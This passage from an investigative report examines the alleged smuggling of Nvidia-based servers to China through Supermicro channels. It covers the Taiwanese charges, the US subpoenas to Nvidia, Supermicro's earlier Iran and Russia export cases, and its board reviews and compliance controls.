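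In all, 74 servers reached China. The 56 that did not were bound for a company in Japan when Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities, according to Taipei Times (2026). Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan that helped to move the earlier eight, PBS NewsHour reports. Prosecutors did not specify in their statement what the officers noticed. But a declaration that the servers would stay in Taiwan is easy to check at the border, because any attempt to export them contradicts it. Customs officers could make this check routinely if server makers gave them the serial numbers of machines sold for use in Taiwan.

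The profits help explain the risk the defendants allegedly took. Prosecutors say the head of Flying Tiger, a man surnamed Chen who is still at large, received more than US$21.2 million from the resale of the 74 servers, about $286,000 per server. The Next Web had earlier reported that B300 servers sold in China for around $1 million, nearly double the US price.

### The Taiwanese charges

Breaking US export controls is not a crime in Taiwan, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). Prosecutors therefore charged eight of the nine defendants with forgery and breach of trust. The forgery charge fits the false end-user documents. Breach of trust covers people who betray interests they are supposed to look after for someone else, and do so for gain, which fits employees accused of deceiving Nvidia and Supermicro. These charges treat the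 two companies as victims, much as the Singapore charges do.

The ninth defendant, the head of an electronics company, allegedly issued four false invoices to hide the flow of illicit proceeds. Prosecutors say this took about NT$39 million from Albatron. They charged him, along with Albatron's chief executive and one of the Supermicro managers, with aggravated breach of trust under Taiwan's securities law. The Korea Times calls this offence embezzlement.

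Reports also differ on the sentences prosecutors are seeking. The Korea Times says up to five years for seven defendants, while PBS NewsHour says the five-year maximum for four. Both can be true if prosecutors want shorter terms for the other three. Prosecutors asked for leniency for the remaining two defendants, who have confessed to all charges and cooperated.

It is unclear who deserves credit for uncovering the scheme. Supermicro said that the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities, while SETN traces the case to a drug investigation. Both accounts could be true, since a drug inquiry could have produced the first lead and Supermicro's help could have led to the arrests later. *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026) reports that prosecutors searched the company's Asia-Pacific headquarters on 29 June. Three days later, Supermicro denied reports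 that the authorities had raided its Taiwan office and said it was cooperating, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026). The company may have been objecting to the word "raid" rather than denying that investigators came.

Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist, The Next Web reports, which leaves fewer buyers to watch. But prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger passed its inspection with help from the Nvidia manager who reported the result, and a shorter list does less to prevent that. To address it, Nvidia would need inspectors who have no stake in the sale.

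### The Nvidia subpoenas and Megaspeed

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the US Department of Justice had sent subpoenas to Nvidia. Prosecutors wanted information about the alleged diversion of Supermicro products and about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that authorities there are also investigating. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) credits Bloomberg with the first report. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that prosecutors were treating Nvidia as a witness. Attorney General Todd Blanche would not discuss the subpoenas but said Nvidia was cooperating and was not a target.

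Nvidia's records could help both inquiries. The company knows which server maker received each GPU, so it can help investigators trace a chip found in China back to an order. It also ran the whitelist in the Taiwanese case. In the Thai case, its staff apparently helped stop the sale, and investigators may want to know whether anyone at Nvidia asked similar questions about Company-1.

Megaspeed is a much larger buyer than Flying Tiger. It recorded US$13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to the controls on China, according to Reuters. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations by the company, and that US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that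 to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

Supermicro denies any link to Megaspeed, which it said "is not and has never been a customer or end user". Supermicro's order books can show whether it ever sold to Megaspeed directly. The claim that Megaspeed was never an end user is harder to verify, because Supermicro knows only the end users its customers declare, unless it has checked where the machines went. Singapore has complained that Supermicro gave only limited help with the Megaspeed inquiry, which implies that investigators there thought the company had relevant records. They have not said publicly that Megaspeed ever held a Supermicro server.

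## Judging the company's response: from Iran and Russia to the 2026 investigation

When a check fails, a server maker has to find out why, stop further sales and fix the check. Supermicro has faced separate allegations that its products reached Iran, Russia and China in violation of US law. It admitted a crime in the Iranian case. The Russian allegations came from an investment firm that stood to profit if Supermicro's shares fell. In the Chinese case, US prosecutors have charged people who worked for Supermicro but have not charged the company.

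### Iran: a guilty plea and three penalties

On 18 September 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty in a federal court in California to one felony count of exporting without a licence. It admitted selling 300 motherboards to Super Net, a company in Dubai, between December 2001 and January 2002, knowing they would go on to Iran. Super Net paid $27,600 for them, and the court fined Supermicro $150,000, according to the US attorney's announcement in LawFuel's *One of First Convictions in Country for Exporting National Security Items*.

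A civil case covered more shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2006) alleges twelve violations in six exports of servers, motherboards and computer cases to Iran through the United Arab Emirates. Six charges were for exporting without a licence, three for selling goods knowing that a violation would occur, and three for stating on export declarations that no licence was required. Supermicro settled for $125,400, 95% of the maximum fine, and neither admitted nor denied the charges. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) collected another $179,327, and its *Enforcement Information for December 1, 2006* (2006) records that Supermicro had not disclosed the matter voluntarily. The three penalties came to about $455,000.

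Burns (2006) points out in *Supermicro Pays the Price for Illegal Exports to Iran* that the computer cases were not on the Commerce Department's control list. They needed permission only because they were going to Iran, so someone checking only the product would have approved them.

BIS argued that Supermicro knew or had reason to know that the exports needed a licence, partly because its senior director of strategic sales, Robert Abreu, knew or had reason to know about the embargo. Abreu later settled his own case for $60,000. *BIS Fines Supermicro Employee $60,000 for Exports to Iran* (Burns, 2007) reports that BIS alleged he had described one shipment in an email as "motherboards to Iran", although he had earlier written to staff about the embargo. If so, more training would not have stopped the sale, and someone outside the sales department needed the power to block it.

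Supermicro set up a new export-control programme in February 2004, more than two years before the plea. The government monitored its exports from then on and had found no further violations by the time of sentencing. In 2008 the chief executive, Charles Liang, told The New York Times that Supermicro had been a new company that did not know every regulation, according to Hindenburg Research's *Super Micro*. That explanation is weak, because the company was eight years old when the shipments began and had admitted knowing where the motherboards were going.

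### Russia: what the trade records show

Hindenburg Research, a short seller that has since closed, published its report on 27 August 2024. It disclosed a short position in Supermicro, meaning it had borrowed and sold shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. This gave it a financial reason to put the worst interpretation on its evidence, but does not make the underlying records wrong.

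Hindenburg Research searched Tradesparq, a commercial database of customs records, for "Supermicro" and "Super Micro" as an exporter, importer or brand name, and reviewed more than 45,000 transactions. By its count, Russia received $60.7 million in Supermicro products between January 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and about $210 million from then until the end of June 2024. The monthly average tripled, from about $2.4 million to $7.4 million.

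About 63% of the later shipments by value fell under tariff code 8471.50, which covers computer processing units. BIS lists goods under this code among those that matter most to Russian weapons production. Most records describe the items only vaguely, for example as motherboards or server platforms. The few that name a chip generally refer to older Intel and AMD processors. The Russian allegations are therefore about Supermicro's control over its resellers and are not evidence that advanced Nvidia GPUs reached Russia.

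An import record names the companies at either end of one shipment, but it does not show who first bought the machine from Supermicro, how many times it changed hands or what Supermicro was told about its destination. A search by brand name also picks up used servers and stock that distributors bought before the invasion. Tradesparq cannot get records from some countries, so the true total may be higher. To connect a shipment to a sale, an investigator would need the serial numbers, which Supermicro could match to its own orders.

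Hindenburg's data support part of Supermicro's account. The company had told investors that it had recorded no revenue from Russia since the day before the invasion, and its direct exports there appear to have stopped. Ten other exporters handled two-thirds of the later shipments, and more than 220 handled the rest. The largest exporters were in Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates.

Some of the resellers were close enough to Supermicro that it might have noticed a problem. Hindenburg found that a company with an office less than two miles from Supermicro's headquarters sent $5.8 million worth of Supermicro products to Niagara Computers, a long-standing Supermicro distributor in Moscow, after the invasion of Ukraine. The sender's finance chief told Hindenburg that the same man ran both businesses. Three newly formed Turkish companies then sent Niagara another $40 million worth. A distributor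 listed on Supermicro's website as an authorised partner also exported about $10 million worth to Russia from Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Supermicro had reason to question such a partner about its customers, but Hindenburg did not publish an invoice or email showing that Supermicro knew where these goods were going.

The report also criticised sales in China. Supermicro owned 30% of a joint venture there and had sold it about $196 million of components since BIS put the majority owner, Fiberhome, on its list of restricted companies in 2020. Supermicro argued that the sales were lawful because the joint venture itself was not on the list. Even if that is correct, it does not show who used the components.

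### What the 2024 review examined

Supermicro first responded that it "does not comment on rumors and speculation", according to Quartz, which could not verify Hindenburg's findings. A special committee of the board gave a fuller answer in December 2024. Its only member was Susie Giordano, a lawyer who joined the board in August 2024 to lead the review. The auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), had raised concerns about governance in July. EY resigned in October, stating that it could no longer rely on Supermicro's management, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest*.

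Giordano hired the law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat. Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024) reports that they collected over nine million documents and interviewed 68 people, but much of this work concerned accounting and the rehiring of former staff. The export review was narrower, covering 11 transactions that EY had singled out and "certain allegations" from the Hindenburg report. It drew on a targeted search of emails and documents from 34 people and relied in part on work that other outside lawyers had already done for Supermicro.

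The committee saw no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to get around export controls or knew that products might be diverted. It identified no products sold to Russian customers or shipped to Russia in breach of the rules then in force. It concluded that Supermicro appeared to have a reasonable export compliance programme. Supermicro did not publish an explanation of the $210 million in shipments. The committee may have traced those goods and found nothing unlawful, or may have looked only at Supermicro's own sales.

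Until then the chief financial officer, David Weigand, had also been chief compliance officer. The committee recommended appointing a separate chief compliance officer, a general counsel and a new chief financial officer. The board adopted all of its recommendations, but Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that Weigand was still chief financial officer 20 months later. None of the published recommendations dealt with resellers or with checking where servers went.

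US authorities have not publicly charged or penalised Supermicro over the Russian shipments. The Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) subpoenaed the company in late 2024 for documents related to the Hindenburg report, according to Mondaq's *Super Micro Subpoenaed by DOJ and SEC Following Short Seller Allegations*. Hindenburg also accused Supermicro of accounting manipulation, so the subpoenas do not show that either agency was investigating exports to Russia.

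The China case has since made the committee's conclusion look too generous. Company-1, the buyer in the US indictment, was already Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in the financial year ending June 2024, with $99.7 million in sales, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*. Prosecutors allege that the scheme was under way during the committee's review. Supermicro has not said whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1, and its disclosures about the review did not mention China. National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026) describes the 2024 export review as largely about Russia. The committee may have answered the question it was given, but the board then had little basis for confidence about sales in Southeast Asia.

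The committee also reviewed the rehiring of nine people who had resigned after an accounting investigation in 2017. It called the decisions reasonable but found lapses in the safeguards around those staff. Supermicro did not name the nine, but Wally Liaw, the cofounder now awaiting trial, fits the description. He left in early 2018, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. He was therefore a director when the board adopted the committee's recommendations.

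### Is Supermicro a victim?

On 19 March 2026, the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment, Supermicro announced in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it had put Liaw and Steven Chang, the Taiwan manager, on leave and ended its relationship with the contractor, Willy Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. On 24 March, Liang wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026) that none of the three still had any relationship with the company. He said that Supermicro appeared to be a victim of "elaborate schemes" that had deceived its compliance team and federal authorities.

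There is some support for this. US prosecutors allege that the defendants used false records to get sales approved, and prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan also treat Supermicro as a party that others deceived. But Liaw was a director and senior vice president, and Supermicro received the revenue from Company-1's orders. US law can hold a company criminally responsible for what employees do in the course of their jobs, if they act at least partly for its benefit. In the Iranian case, BIS relied on what one sales director knew to argue that Supermicro itself knew. Supermicro could therefore have been deceived and still be liable, although prosecutors have so far chosen not to charge it.

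Liang also promoted DeAnna Luna to acting chief compliance officer. She worked on trade compliance at Intel and Teledyne before joining Supermicro in 2024 as vice president for global trade and sanctions compliance. She knows the existing compliance system well, but she held a senior post in it during much of the period the indictment covers. Nobody has accused her of wrongdoing. Supermicro advertised several more jobs in import and export compliance after the indictment.

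### The August 2026 findings

Supermicro (2026) announced two inquiries on 7 April. General counsel Yitai Hu would lead an internal review of the trade compliance programme, and Luna would now report to him. Two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, would investigate the matters in the indictment. The directors hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in AlixPartners as forensic accountants.

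Supermicro (2026) published the results of the directors' investigation on 20 August in a short press release. The investigators had reviewed the transactions in the indictment and those of "a selection of other customers" who bought restricted products. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, or of any actual diversion of restricted products by the company. They also did not find that Supermicro had sold controlled products directly to known restricted parties or locations. The company took action against several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct. It dismissed some of them, but did not say how many or what they had done.

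The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president until March. The finding is reassuring about the executives who remain, but it does not show that senior management was unaware of the scheme while it was allegedly happening. The finding that Supermicro made no direct sales to restricted parties could also be correct even if every allegation in the indictment is true, because the alleged diversion ran through Company-1, a buyer not known to be restricted.

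Supermicro has also not said how the investigators chose the other customers, how many they included or whether anyone visited those customers' data centres. A sample of the buyers with the most warning signs would be much more informative than a random one. Forensic accountants can trace orders and payments, but they cannot establish where a server is now.

The investigators also concluded that Supermicro's compliance staff had acted in good faith, which is hard to reconcile with parts of the indictment. As Gerut recounts, the "friendly" auditor whom Chang allegedly arranged was a Supermicro employee, who inspected Company-1 in late 2024. During the August 2025 audit, a compliance employee was allegedly off-site, enjoying entertainment paid for by Company-1. Supermicro has not explained this apparent conflict, but the investigators may have decided that these people were careless or misled,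 or that the auditor did not belong to the compliance team.

The investigation was more independent than an ordinary internal review. Angel had spent 37 years at the accounting firm Deloitte and joined the board only in March 2025, and both outside firms had reputations to protect. But Tally Liu had been a director since 2019 and had served with Liaw for more than two years. He also chaired the audit committee when the investigation began. Angel had served with Liaw for about a year, a period that included the alleged shipments of April and May 2025. Two of the company's three founders, Liang and his wife Sara Liu (no relation to Tally Liu), were still on the board that received the results.

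The board adopted all the investigators' recommendations on export compliance, but Supermicro has not published them, so outsiders cannot check whether it carries them out. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summed up the announcement as "nothing to see here", Gerut reports. A company facing criminal inquiries has reason to keep details private, since prosecutors or shareholders could use them against it, but it has less reason to withhold a general description of its new controls.

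### Inquiries that continued after the review

Before the investigation ended, Supermicro received the grand jury subpoena that delayed Liaw's trial. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that Liaw's lawyer disclosed the subpoena on 10 June 2026, and confirms the new trial date of March 2027. Prosecutors wanted documents about Liaw and the other defendants. The SEC has separately subpoenaed records about customers, including the one in the indictment. Companies that are only witnesses also receive grand jury subpoenas, so the grand jury subpoena does not show that prosecutors plan to charge Supermicro, but it does let them obtain evidence that the company has not published.

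Supermicro did not mention the subpoena or the Taiwanese investigation when it announced its findings. According to Joseph Chen (2026), in *Supermicro*, the company had in July called itself a cooperating party in Taiwan and suspended the employees concerned. The Taiwanese charges over Flying Tiger's servers came four days after the August announcement, and Supermicro has not said whether its investigators looked at those sales.

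On 1 July, Monica Chen (2026) reported in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* that the investigations had led Nvidia to tighten its checks on AI servers. Nvidia's clearest known step was to shorten the whitelist of Asian customers.

The table sets out what is public about four controls that address weaknesses in these cases.

| Control | Status | What is known |
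|---|---|---|
| Buyer screening | Announced by Supermicro; tightening reported at Nvidia | Supermicro's export policy already promised "red flag screening" in 2024, according to Hindenburg Research. It has not published any changes since the indictment. |
| Serial-number verification | Not disclosed | Supermicro has not said whether inspectors must switch on servers and compare their internal serial numbers with factory records. |
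| Unannounced visits | Not disclosed | Supermicro has audited customers' sites, but has not said whether it now does so without warning. |
| Separation of sales from approval | Not disclosed | The acting compliance chief reports to the general counsel. Supermicro has not said whether sales executives can still get a hold lifted. |
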